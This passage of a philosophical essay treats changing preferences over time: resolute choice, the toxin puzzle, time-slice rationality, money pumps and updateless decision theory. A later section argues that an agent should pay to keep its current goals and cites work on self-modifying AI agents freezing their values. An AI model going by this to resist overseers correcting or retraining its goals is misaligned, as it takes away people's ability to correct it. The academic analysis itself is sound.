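| Takes 60 on day 0 and gives up the later sums | 60 | 0 |

If the day-0 self can buy the bond or take the 60, both selves do better when the day-0 self can rely on the day-1 self to wait. The day-1 self then benefits from being trustworthy, much as the farmer does. If the day-0 self has no such alternative, the day-1 self loses 25 by waiting and gets nothing in return. So the case for cooperation depends on the earlier self having had an option that the later self would have liked even less than waiting.

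Gauthier's test doesn't clearly settle the version where the day-0 self can do nothing. By the day-0 self's standards the plan is better than no plan (75 to 50), but by the day-1 self's standards it is worse (75 to 100). Gauthier says in a note that he is not concerned with people who change their minds because their values have changed, so he doesn't say which standard to use. Bratman's account supports waiting, because an agent that takes the 100 will wish on day 2 that it had the 150. A critic could reply that the day-1 self has already given day 2 the half weight it thinks day 2 deserves.

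Adrian Piper would extend resoluteness to cases where the agent's goals have changed. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice* she reads McClennen as defending plans that make sense to the agent both when adopting them and when acting on them. She argues that an agent can have reason to be resolute even when this doesn't maximise utility, which would make resoluteness something like a Kantian law of rationality. McClennen understandably resists this, since his answer to defenders of separability was that the agent's own interests favour resoluteness, and he would lose that answer if the later self's interests no longer mattered.

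The same difficulty is sharper for an egoist who is about to be copied. One copy will have a choice between taking 1 unit of pleasure for itself and giving the other copy 2. The original's plan is to give the 2. That plan is good for the original, but the copy that carries it out gets nothing, when it would have had 1 without a plan. Nor would that copy regret taking the 1, since it doesn't care about the other copy's pleasure.

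Gauthier considers a farmer who risks similar bad luck. Exchanging help with his neighbour has an 80% chance of leaving him with a payoff of 8 and a 20% chance of leaving him with 0, while harvesting alone would give him 5. The exchange has an expected payoff of 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, and by Gauthier's test he need not keep it. The neighbour foresees this and won't help. Gauthier's remedy is to judge a whole policy of giving assurances, so that gains on some occasions can make up for losses on others. This could work for an egoist that had often benefited from the restraint of other copies, but not for one that divides only once.

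If each copy instead had the same choice, both would get 2 by keeping the plan and 1 by abandoning it. Gauthier had earlier held that an agent should follow through on any commitment that was reasonable when they made it. Under this view, which is close to updateless choice, even the copy that only loses should keep the plan. He gave it up because it could require someone to carry out a threat that they knew would ruin them.

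### Kavka's toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case that separates the reasons for intending something from the reasons for doing it. An eccentric billionaire offers a person a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If they have the intention at midnight, the money will be in their account by morning, and they can keep it whether or not they drink. Kavka rules out hypnotists and any arrangement that would penalise the person for not drinking.

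Most people would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the person either has the money or doesn't, and drinking will only make them ill. They can work this out before midnight, and if they are sure they won't drink, they can't sincerely intend to. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention, but people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them. They also need to think they will have some reason to act on it.

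The person's tastes don't change between midnight and the afternoon, so the puzzle arises even with constant goals. The billionaire is one of the predictors that the proof about constant goals had to exclude. Gauthier says the person should drink. They will be better off rich and ill for a day than if they had never formed the intention, so the plan passes his test. He adds that, if it would convince the billionaire, a sensible person would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch with a timer set to release the toxin into their mouth, though deciding to drink would earn the same money and let them sleep better.

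Gauthier's opponents can agree that it would be rational to form the intention to drink the toxin, if one could, and still deny that it is rational to drink it. Parfit (2001) takes Gauthier to hold that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that the agent can expect to be best for them. An earlier example of Parfit's suggests why someone might reject this view. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. He then tells the robber to go ahead, so the threats become useless. Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that what he says under its influence is rational. Gauthier concedes that his opponents' position is consistent, but objects that it requires rational people to outwit their own rationality.

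Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin puzzle partly because he is concerned with later regret. Unlike someone who never saves for retirement, someone who gets the money and then refuses to drink the toxin will have no reason to regret it the next day.

The puzzle also arises in everyday situations. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes a runner who tries to get started by making a deal with themselves to stop after three laps instead of the usual four. But the runner foresees that after three laps a fourth will seem worth running, so the deal doesn't motivate them and they don't run at all. Some philosophers say that people in such situations are merely unlucky to have no way to bind themselves. Greene replies that they would also do well if they could charm whoever was predicting their behaviour, yet nobody would blame their losses on a lack of charm. In his view,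 they lose the reward because of the choice they are going to make.

### Acting against one's preferences

If the day-1 self waits for the 150 because it has come to prefer waiting, the plan seems to have worked by changing its preferences, which is a form of precommitment. If it waits without having come to prefer it, it is acting against its own preferences, and a critic will ask how it can do that, or why it should. McClennen discusses a blunt version of this objection in the chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice* in his 1990 book. According to this objection, people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, so those who set out to be resolute will end up behaving like naive agents. If so, the fact that resolute agents would do better is no criticism of sophisticated ones.

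McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, answers that a resolute agent never acts against its present preferences among *actions*. The day-1 self may rank the 100 above the 150 when it considers the outcomes in isolation, and still prefer the action that completes its plan. McClennen thinks such context-dependent preferences can be rational because they are useful. This is a good answer if the day-0 self turned down the bond or the 60, since the day-1 self can see what it gained from being reliable. If the day-0 self had no alternative, the day-1 self can see no such gain, so it would need a liking for keeping plans, which McClennen hoped to do without.

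Andreou allows for the other possibility, that resolute people do act against their preferences. She treats preferences as comparative evaluations that often, but not always, guide choices. People also act from habit, or follow through on an earlier plan without deliberating, so someone can prefer to have the 100 and still wait. Whether waiting is rational is a separate question, and here she questions arguments like Gauthier's, which use one standard for ways of deliberating and another for acts. A way of deliberating is judged by its results as a whole, but an act is judged by what it leads to from that moment on. Andreou suggests that the apparent conflict goes away if one judges both in the same way. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is profitable as a whole, but the last step is bad taken by itself, and so is following any procedure that recommends it.

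In work since 2014, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman suggests that when rationality favours sticking to a plan, it may also put pressure on the agent to prefer doing so. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think many cases of temptation need no resoluteness at all. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web loses nothing by browsing for one more second, but has to stop at some point. They don't need to decide in advance when to stop, as long as they stop in time to finish the memo. But this person still wants to finish it, and Tenenbaum and Raffman's advice doesn't help a self that no longer wants what the plan was for.

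## Letting each self decide for itself

A later self that no longer wants what a plan was meant to achieve may have no reason to carry out the plan. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden argues that the standards of rationality apply to a person at one moment (a "time-slice"), not to a person over a whole life. On this view, a conflict between the day-0 self and the day-1 self is no more irrational than a conflict between two people with different tastes.

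Hedden states the view as two principles. The first is that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time don't depend directly on the attitudes they have at other times. An earlier plan can matter only through its effect on the person's present state of mind. The second is that people should treat their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes the same way as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

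### Selves as separate people

Hedden denies that people must agree with themselves over time in a way that they need not agree with others. He starts with an example that seems to count against this. Frank is a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new, while the physicists at a conference in Frankfurt hold a dozen different views between them. Only Frank seems irrational. Hedden explains that the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same all day. If the physicists all had the same evidence, they ought to agree too.

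Hedden's view is easier to defend for goals than for beliefs, because few people think that everyone with the same evidence must want the same things. If two people may want different things, it isn't obvious why two selves of one agent may not.

In one of his arguments, a woman enters a teletransporter in New York, which destroys her body and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether both duplicates, one of them or neither is the same person as the original. But what the duplicate in Los Angeles should believe depends only on her evidence. Similarly, when the egoist is copied, it seems we can ask what the copy with the choice should do, given what it wants, without first deciding whether it is the person who made the plan.

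A group can also be dynamically inconsistent even when no member is. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv prove that when people discount the future at different rates and must share one stream of consumption, any efficient way of combining their preferences is dynamically inconsistent unless it follows one person's preferences alone.

For example, suppose Ann multiplies a payoff by 0.9 for each day of delay and Bob multiplies it by 0.5. They choose between 100 each on day 1 and 140 each on day 2 by adding up what each option is worth to them. On day 0, the 100 is worth 90 to Ann and 50 to Bob, a total of 140. The 140 is worth 113.4 to Ann and 35 to Bob, a total of 148.4, so they plan to wait. On day 1, the 100 is worth 100 to each of them, a total of 200. The 140 is worth 126 to Ann and 70 to Bob, a total of 196, so they take the 100. Their joint choice changes even though Ann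 prefers to wait on both days and Bob prefers the 100 on both days.

In Jackson and Yariv's experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. This means that inconsistent choices need not come from an irrational chooser, though it doesn't prove that one person is a group.

### Why a sequence of acts is not an option

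Separate selves can still do badly together. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) adapts a case of Parfit's about a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a binding contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he does both, the gifts will cancel out. The table shows how he ranks the outcomes, with 1 as the best.

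| | Rank at age 20 | Rank at age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only to the left | 1 | 4 |
| Gives to neither | 2 | 2 |
| Gives to both | 3 | 3 |
| Gives only to the right | 4 | 1 |

At 20 he does better by signing, whatever he does later, and at 60 he does better by giving to the right, whatever he did earlier. He therefore gives away the whole inheritance for nothing, although at both ages he would rather have kept it. His two selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both would prefer that neither did.

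One might say that he must be irrational, because he ought to make each gift but ought not to make both, so whatever he does will be wrong. Hedden denies that he ought not to make both. In Hedden's view, "ought" applies only to a person's options, and a sequence of acts at 20 and 60 is not an option for anyone.

Hedden bases his argument on the conditions that an option must meet. A person must be able to take it and believe that it is under her control. A hiker who doubts that she can cross a flooded creek isn't irrational to look for another way, even if she would have made it across. A person's options must also depend only on her beliefs and desires. If two hikers have the same state of mind but only one is strong enough to cross, it would be odd to criticise one and praise the other for making the same choice. Hedden thinks that only decisions meet all these conditions. At 20 the nobleman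 can decide to sign now and give nothing at 60, but whether he sticks to that decision will be up to his older self.

This doesn't excuse everything the nobleman might do. Suppose that at 20 he was sure he would carry out whatever he decided, but he decided only to sign and put off deciding about the other gift. Then he was irrational, because he could have decided on the outcome he liked best, which was to give to the left and never to the right. If he did decide on that but changed his mind at 60, he had a false belief about what he would do, and none of his decisions was irrational.

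The view has some strange consequences. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hedden's *Reasons Without Persons* describes a student called Capricious Carrie, who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, for no particular reason, and never finishes a degree. If rationality applies to one self at a time, none of her selves need be irrational. A defender can reply that steady intentions, like a good memory, are useful but not required for being rational.

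*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that this leaves out at least one rule that applies across time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Someone who has decided to visit a friend in March should at some point decide how to get there. But the rule seems to apply only while the person still has the plan, so it gives little help to an earlier self whose successor has dropped the plan.

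### Intending that a later self will act

Anthony DiGiovanni defends Hedden's view in an online essay, mainly against people who think an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. The selves he discusses mostly share their values but differ in what they know. His central distinction between intending that a later self will do something and binding it to do so also applies to selves with different goals. An intention neither binds the later self nor obliges it to act, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige others to follow it.

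One objection is that people always act some time after they decide, so they must be able to rely on their earlier intentions. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant changes in between, or else the earlier decision already determines what the person will do. He also accepts that people can often get their later selves to do things by changing what those selves will want, rather than just by forming an intention. Someone who works up the willpower to go to the gym will find it easier, once there, to exercise than to go home. Someone who promises to keep a secret would probably feel guilty about revealing it later.

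The plan to wait for the 150 might work the same way. If the day-1 self would feel bad enough about breaking the plan to cancel the 25 it gains by taking the 100, it will wait. If not, the day-0 self has an intention but no commitment. DiGiovanni worries that people confuse the two and expect their intentions to bring benefits that only a real commitment would.

This also suggests an answer to McClennen, who complained that a sophisticated agent pays for a bond when it could simply wait. DiGiovanni considers a similar question about a traveller stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if the driver expects to be paid in the city. The traveller would gladly set up a costly device to force himself to pay, so why doesn't he just pay when he gets there? DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the traveller's mother, if she met them in the city, wouldn't burn $5 because the driver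 demanded it. She cares about the traveller's survival as much as he does, but he is already safe.

### How both selves can lose by trading

The standard objection to letting each self decide is that the agent can lose money for nothing. Suppose a naive agent with a present bias of 1/2 is due to receive 100 on day 1. On day 0, a trader offers to swap this for 150 on day 2, charging a fee of 24. The day-0 self prefers the 150 even after the fee, so it accepts, expecting to keep the 150. On day 1, the trader offers to swap back for another 24. The day-1 self prefers the 100 even after the fee, so it accepts too. The agent now has its original 100 and has paid the trader 48.

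| | Worth to the day-0 self | Worth to the day-1 self |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 50 | 100 |
| First swap only | 75 − 24 = 51 | 75 |
| Both swaps | 50 − 24 − 12 = 14 | 100 − 24 = 76 |

The day-0 self gives the day-1 fee half weight, so it counts that fee as 12. The day-1 self ignores the first fee because it can't get that money back. Both selves would have been better off if the agent had never met the trader. The day-1 self still did the best it could, since the 100 was already gone by the time it had a choice, and buying the 100 back left it better off by 1.

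A sophisticated day-0 self avoids the loss by refusing the first swap. It foresees that its successor will make the second, so it expects to end up with 14 if it accepts and 50 if it refuses. It would refuse even if the first swap were free, because its successor's fee would still cost it 12. If the trader makes the first swap irreversible, the day-0 self pays the 24 and ends up with 51 after the fee. If the swap stays reversible, it refuses and forgoes the 150. That leaves it only 1 worse off than an irreversible swap at the same fee would, but almost 25 worse off than a nearly free one would.

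Competition can also protect such agents. Yariv and Laibson's *Safety in Markets* (2004) shows that in a competitive market without transaction costs, a series of trades that leaves someone strictly worse off is almost always impossible. With transaction costs, they find such losses plausible only when people misjudge their own future behaviour. In the example, another trader could charge less than 24 and still make money, and an agent that swaps back and forth for free loses nothing. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* adds that nobody can impoverish a consumer in a market if her changing tastes produce choices that a single fixed utility function could also produce.

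### When foresight is not enough

Refusing the first swap protects the sophisticated agent because the second swap is possible only after the first. Hedden describes a money pump, due to Dougherty, in which refusing one swap doesn't block the others. A person who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple starts with one of each. They are offered three swaps in turn, for 10 cents each: cherry for blueberry, blueberry for apple, and apple for cherry. Each swap is available whatever they did about the others, and each looks worthwhile when it is offered. If they accept all three, they end up with the same pies and 30 cents less.

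The same idea works against the agent with present bias. Suppose it is initially entitled to both the 100 on day 1 and the 150 on day 2. On day 0 it can swap the 100 for a second 150 on day 2, and on day 1 it can swap one 150 for an immediate 100. Each swap costs 24, and the day-1 offer is available whatever the agent did on day 0.

| | Worth to the day-0 self | Worth to the day-1 self |
|---|---|---|
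| No swaps | 125 | 175 |
| Day-0 swap only | 126 | 150 |
| Day-1 swap only | 88 | 176 |
| Both swaps | 89 | 151 |

Each self gains 1 by swapping, whatever the other does. So a sophisticated agent makes both swaps, knowing it will end up with what it started with but 48 poorer. The day-0 self loses 36 and the day-1 self loses 24, compared with making no swaps.

### Gustafsson's money pumps

A loss like this might seem to prove that the agent's goals are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends this kind of reasoning at length, though his targets are different. He argues that preferences are irrational if they would lead an otherwise rational agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face.

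His first target is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the simplest pump, it trades around the circle, paying a little for the last trade. But an agent that sees the trades coming can reason backward and stop partway. *Money Pump with Foresight* gets around this by having the exploiter persist with offers the agent has refused. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz criticize this pump for assuming that the agent would keep trusting itself to be rational even after choosing irrationally.

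Their own pump avoids this assumption. The agent has A, and the exploiter first offers to leave it alone for a fee small enough that the agent prefers A minus the fee to B. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses again, C. The agent prefers C to A, so it would accept C at the last stage. Its choice at the second stage would therefore be between B and C, and it would take B. Its choice at the first stage is then between B and A minus the fee, so it pays. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also avoid the assumption in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, where they discuss agents whose choices depend on whether they know the odds.

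Some critics object that the agent has done nothing wrong by paying, because at the first stage it couldn't make its later selves keep A. Gustafsson agrees that the payment seems rational. He is criticising the agent's preferences, which run in a circle and so prevent the agent from relying on itself to keep A. Arif Ahmed proposes that the agent should avoid options that might lead to a result it would have rejected at the start. Gustafsson replies that this rule doesn't answer the backward reasoning, which still shows that refusing to pay is irrational. In an online exchange about a similar proposal, Gustafsson says that a later self shouldn't care that the agent could have chosen something better earlier.

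Gustafsson agrees with Hedden on that point and rejects resolute choice for much the same reason. He thinks it is irrational for people to act against their preferences at the moment of choice, and that having adopted a plan doesn't by itself give them a reason to keep to it. But the two disagree about what to conclude when an agent who follows this advice loses money.

Gustafsson's arguments don't cover changing goals. He holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout each money pump and says there seems to be nothing irrational about revising them. His reply to Hedden, who had compared the selves of an exploited agent to players in a prisoner's dilemma, also relies on fixed preferences. Gustafsson points out that those players have a dilemma only because they want different things. Selves that have the same preferences, and know what the earlier ones have done, should be able to coordinate.

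This is a strong reply when the agent's preferences are circular. But Hedden's comparison holds for the nobleman and for the pump with two entitlements, because in both cases the selves want different things. Gustafsson's answer about what the agent can secure doesn't carry over to these cases either. Someone with circular preferences has them all at once and can be criticised for the combination. The agent with present bias loses because the day-0 self's preferences conflict with the day-1 self's, although each set is coherent on its own.

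It isn't always obvious that an agent's preferences have changed. Hedden discusses another case of Dougherty's, about a patient who cares only about future pain and dislikes uncertainty about how much there will be. A coin toss has decided between two courses of surgery, but the patient doesn't know the result. The first course is four hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the second is three hours on Thursday. On Monday the patient can take a pill that shortens Thursday's surgery by 29 minutes on the first course and lengthens it by 31 on the second. On Wednesday, after a drug has erased any memory of Tuesday, the patient can take another pill that lengthens Thursday's surgery by 30 minutes on the first course and shortens it by 30 on the second.

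Each pill narrows the range of possible pain still ahead, so the patient takes both and has one more minute of surgery than if they had taken neither. The patient could describe the rule in the same words on both days, but it is an indexical goal. By Wednesday any pain on Tuesday is in the past, so the rule ranks the outcomes differently on the two days.

### A loss for one self and a loss for all

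When the day-1 self takes the 100 instead of waiting, the day-0 self loses 25 and the day-1 self gains 25. Anyone who says the agent lost has taken the day-0 self's side. The same is true when the egoist's copy takes 1 unit of pleasure and deprives the other copy of 2. Defenders of the time-slice view don't have to explain such losses, because people with different goals often gain at each other's expense.

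Defenders of the time-slice view still have to explain outcomes that every self counts as a loss, such as the 48 paid to the trader or the nobleman's wasted inheritance. In the first pump, the naive day-0 self wrongly expected to keep the 150. That belief was irrational if the self had good evidence that it would swap back, and just mistaken otherwise. In the second pump, no self made a mistake. On the time-slice view, the selves failed to coordinate, even though each did the best it could given what the other would do. Similarly, when both prisoners defect in a prisoner's dilemma, people don't usually conclude that the pair is an irrational agent.

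Hedden adds that a harmful attitude need not be irrational. Some psychologists have found that overrating their own talents makes people happier and more successful, but nobody thinks an accurate view of one's talents is irrational. He suggests circular preferences may still be irrational, but for a reason unrelated to money, since a person can't have more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A. There may be no similar argument against goals that change.

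Hedden and DiGiovanni both accept that an agent able to prevent these losses should do so. Hedden says that a rational person who knows they can bind their later selves will not perform a series of acts like the nobleman's. In a note he considers the stronger claim that rationality requires people to have this ability, and he thinks Bratman's work might support it. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own view of options, since a self that can't bind its successors can't be at fault for not doing so. Still, a self that could easily acquire the ability, and knows what it will lose without it, would have good reason to acquire it.

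The reply is most convincing when the selves share a lasting aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy focuses on people who keep certain large concerns throughout their lives but serve them badly. It grants that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that they have no such concerns.

Being able to bind a later self also doesn't make the earlier self cooperative. If the young nobleman could control what he did at 60, Hedden says, he would give to the left and prevent himself from ever giving to the right. This would save half the inheritance but give his older self the outcome he ranks last. In the pump with two entitlements, a day-0 self with the same power would make its own swap and block the next one. It would get 126, and the day-1 self would get 150, less than the 151 it gets when both swap. Two prisoners who can talk may agree to cooperate because each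 has something to offer the other. The 60-year-old has nothing to offer the 20-year-old, who acts first and can impose his choice.

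## Fixing one's goals before they part

The young nobleman could save half of his inheritance by controlling what he did at 60. If he could edit his motivations, he could instead make sure he still wanted at 60 what he wanted at 20. His older self would then never want to give to the political right, so his younger self would not need to block the gift.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

Suppose an agent has the utility function $u$ now and will have $v$ later, when it makes some observation $o$ and then acts. Let $a_u(o)$ be the act that $u$ ranks highest after $o$, and $a_v(o)$ the act that $v$ ranks highest. Whatever the agent observes, $a_u(o)$ is at least as good by the standard of $u$, so

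$$\sum_o P(o)\,E[u \mid o, a_u(o)] \;\ge\; \sum_o P(o)\,E[u \mid o, a_v(o)].$$

By its present standards, the agent expects the left side if it keeps $u$ and the right side if it lets its goals change. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as the difference to keep its goals. In the example of the 100 and the 150, the day-0 self gives days 1 and 2 the same weight of 1/2. If it could preserve those weights, its day-1 self would wait, so it would give up as much as 25 to preserve them, the same as for an irrevocable bond.

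This method has some advantages over ropes and bonds. The later self keeps all its options, so it can still take the train when there is a storm warning. Because it still prefers what the plan requires, it also doesn't have to act against its preferences at the moment of choice, which Gustafsson thought irrational.

Tom Everitt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning agents in 2016. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then has an incentive to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. An agent that doesn't foresee the effects may change its goals by accident.

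That result assumes that an agent's goals will stay the same unless the agent changes them. James Miller and colleagues warned in 2019 that theorists should not take this for granted, since a rational artificial agent might discount the future inconsistently and so be unable to trust its later self to carry out its plans. By the inequality above, such an agent has a reason to change how it discounts. It would be preserving its current weights rather than the rule that produces new weights tomorrow.

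The inequality assumes that the agent's goals affect the world only through its actions, but other people may respond to the goals themselves. The man who took a drug to make a robber's threats useless did better by his own standards because he changed his motives.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

It is harder to say what keeping a goal would involve when the goal is "my pleasure" and the agent will soon become two people, each using "my" to refer to themselves. Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three possible designs for a selfish agent.

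The simplest design is an agent whose utility depends on its own perceptions. Wei Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises the reward it receives through its senses. Another design has a fixed utility function over states of the world, and this function includes a description detailed enough to pick out one individual. The last design is an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

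An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would not choose to change its own goals or decision rule when it could. The egoist who is about to be copied is a test case, because before the copying it wants the copy that gets the choice to give the other copy 2 units of pleasure rather than take 1 for itself.

| What the agent cares about | What the copy with the choice does | Reflectively consistent? |
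|---|---|---|
| Its own perceptions | Takes the 1 | No |
| Whoever fits a fixed description | Gives the 2 if the description fits both copies equally, takes the 1 if it fits only itself | Yes |
| Whoever has made all the same observations | Takes the 1 | No |

The agent that learns whom to care about values both copies until one of them discovers that it has the choice. That copy then stops caring about the other. An agent with a fixed description of itself doesn't change in this way, but Wei Dai points out that people can't have started out like this, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. He thinks people may be selfish in one of the other two ways, or may have started that way and later changed themselves into agents with fixed goals.

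Suppose an agent notices that its observations keep narrowing whom it cares about. It could *freeze* its values by writing a description of those it cares about now into a utility function that never changes. Or it could decide that its observations were never a good reason to stop caring about anyone, and *rewind* its values to an earlier state. If it rewinds them to before its first observation, it is no longer selfish.

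Wei Dai expects that an artificial agent would freeze its values, because it would judge each option by the values it has at the time. The inequality supports him, since it compares futures by the agent's current $u$. Judged by its own values, the copy with the choice would lose 1 unit of pleasure by rewinding and gain nothing. People, however, also ask whether their values are mistaken, by a standard that Wei Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", so they might decide to rewind. He also considers leaving the inconsistency alone, because people may value a way of deciding that isn't too alien to them. He doesn't choose among these options.

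### When a predictor rewards what the agent would have done

As evidence that two of the designs are reflectively inconsistent, Wei Dai points out that both would refuse to pay in a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version in which a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

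| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay on heads | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Would refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the agent wants to be someone who pays. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses the agent $10. Agents that follow causal decision theory refuse to pay, and so do those that follow evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what the agent should expect if it learned it had done it. *Updateless choice* means following the policy that was best before any observation, so an updateless agent pays.

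The proof that an agent with one fixed goal keeps to its plan fails here because of the predictor. The event $E$ is now heads, and the plan's instruction for heads also determines whether the agent receives $100 on tails, so the terms outside $E$ no longer cancel.

The conflict can arise without an indexical goal. If Omega offered the same deal in paperclips, an agent that wanted only paperclips would wish beforehand to be someone who pays. But if it updated on seeing heads, it would refuse. A shared goal therefore makes copies agree about what would be best, but it doesn't make an agent reflectively consistent if the agent updates and might meet a predictor.

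*Transparent Newcomb* raises the same problem with two boxes. The small box contains $1,000, the big one contains either $10,000 or nothing, and the agent can see inside both. A very accurate predictor put $10,000 in the big box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the small box no matter what it saw in the big one. An agent that sees an empty big box seems to have no reason to leave the $1,000. Yet agents that would leave it almost always find the big box full and get $10,000, while those that would take it find the big box empty and get $1,000.

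In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a version with a million dollars in place of the $10,000. He says the rational choice is to take both boxes, because this always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Most people who take one box leave with a million, but he does not accept that this makes their choice rational.

Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* approaches the problem as a designer would. Someone advising an agent that already sees an empty big box will tell it to take the $1,000 in the small one. A designer, however, must choose a decision procedure for the whole problem, including the prediction, and an agent built to leave the small box won't normally see an empty big one. In Demski's view, it is odd to criticise a design for how it handles a situation it prevents. A commenter on his essay notes, however, that if the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing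 a *full* box, the agent may as well take the small box whenever the big one is empty.

The designer's argument also depends on which predictors are around. The ordinary Newcomb's problem is the same except that the big box is opaque, and people sometimes argue that it pays to bind oneself in advance to take only that box. Schwarz objects that this argument wrongly assumes the binding makes a difference only in Newcomb's problem. For example, a different predictor could pay a million dollars to people who would take both boxes, and an agent with the same binding would miss out on that money.

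### Updating as a change of goals

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, thinks much of what people call updateless behaviour amounts to keeping one's preferences the same. In an online essay, he imagines a creature whose goals change every day. On Monday it would like to stop its goals from changing, but on Tuesday it isn't making a mistake when it pursues Tuesday's goals.

Christiano then turns to a man called Paul, who is copied before a bell rings at 8 a.m. At first Paul knows he cares about both copies, but by the time the bell rings he cares about only one. Christiano thinks the inconsistency comes from this change in what Paul cares about, and that no theory of how to pursue one's goals will remove it.

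Christiano gives the same diagnosis of transparent Newcomb. At the start, the agent cares about every version of itself that might exist, in proportion to its probability. When it sees an empty box, it stops caring about the versions that see a full one. Its choice then works against those versions, which it would have regarded as a tragedy at the start.

There is a formal reason why one can redescribe updating in this way. Expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility. Suppose an agent never changes its probabilities, but after observing $E$ it multiplies the utility of each state by a weight $c(w)$, which is 1 inside $E$ and 0 outside. It then ranks plans by

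$$\sum_w P(w)\,c(w)\,u(f(w)) \;=\; P(E)\sum_{w\in E} P(w\mid E)\,u(f(w)).$$

Since $P(E)$ is the same for every plan, the agent makes the same choices as one that conditionalises on $E$. An observer therefore can't tell from its behaviour whether it has updated its beliefs or stopped caring about the states outside $E$. In Wei Dai's learning design, the agent literally stops caring about those states, whereas an updateless agent keeps $c(w)$ at 1 everywhere.

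Christiano's description helps explain why an agent would want to overrule a later self that knows more than it does. This would be strange if the two had the same goals, but not if the later self has stopped caring about something the earlier one values.

However, the idea of caring about other versions of oneself is hard to apply in some cases. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* replaces Omega's coin with the parity of the quadrillionth digit of pi. An agent that doesn't know the digit should still want to be someone who pays. But if the parity is the one that requires it to pay, no version of the agent in any possible world receives the reward. Paying can then count as merely keeping its preferences only if the agent cares about what would happen in a world that could not exist.

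Christiano also suggests that an agent looking at an empty box might be in the predictor's imagination. In that case, leaving the small box with its $1,000 could bring $10,000 to a real person outside. This is an ordinary reason to leave the $1,000, but only if the agent cares about that person, so it wouldn't persuade a selfish copy. The agent also has to guess why someone is imagining it. A commenter points out that the predictor imagining it could be one who rewards people for taking both boxes.

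In an interview with Robert Wiblin, published as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano calls the dispute over updatelessness largely semantic. He thinks the two sides find different questions interesting and use words like "right" differently. If he is correct, people who disagree about whether to pay Omega may simply have different preferences.

Demski doesn't think the disagreement is so easily resolved. In *Coherent Care* he writes that an agent is normally a collection of parts with related purposes, as when a shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and that good advice shouldn't set those parts against each other. But he allows an agent to refuse to pay Omega if it wants its utility in the real world and not in some other one, because how the coin landed then bears on what it cares about. At the extremes, an agent for which every fact matters in this way updates on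 everything, while an agent that is certain about what matters updates on nothing. Demski hasn't fully worked out this account, but it allows for Christiano's point that whether to pay depends partly on what the agent wants.

### Mixing goals before a split

Sometimes an agent doesn't know what its later self will want. Christiano argues that an agent whose preferences are about to change at random into either A or B should pay to have them change into a suitably weighted mixture of the two instead.

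Suppose a coin toss will decide what an agent cares about. On heads, it will care only about art and can make either 1 painting or 2 songs. On tails, it will care only about music and can make either 1 song or 2 paintings. If it lets its goals change, it makes 1 painting on heads and 1 song on tails, an average of half a painting and half a song. If it instead gives art and music equal weight however the coin lands, it makes 2 songs on heads and 2 paintings on tails, an average of 1 of each. Judged before the toss, equal weighting is better for both goals.

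In this example, keeping a mixture is much the same as never changing, provided the agent started out caring equally about art and music. Christiano considers this an unusually strong reason to avoid changing preferences. He is less sure about other kinds of change. He would resolve to keep caring about his copies after learning which one he was, but he doubts that an agent should always prevent its preferences from changing unless it would give up very little by doing so. He also does not particularly want to reverse changes that have already happened to his values.

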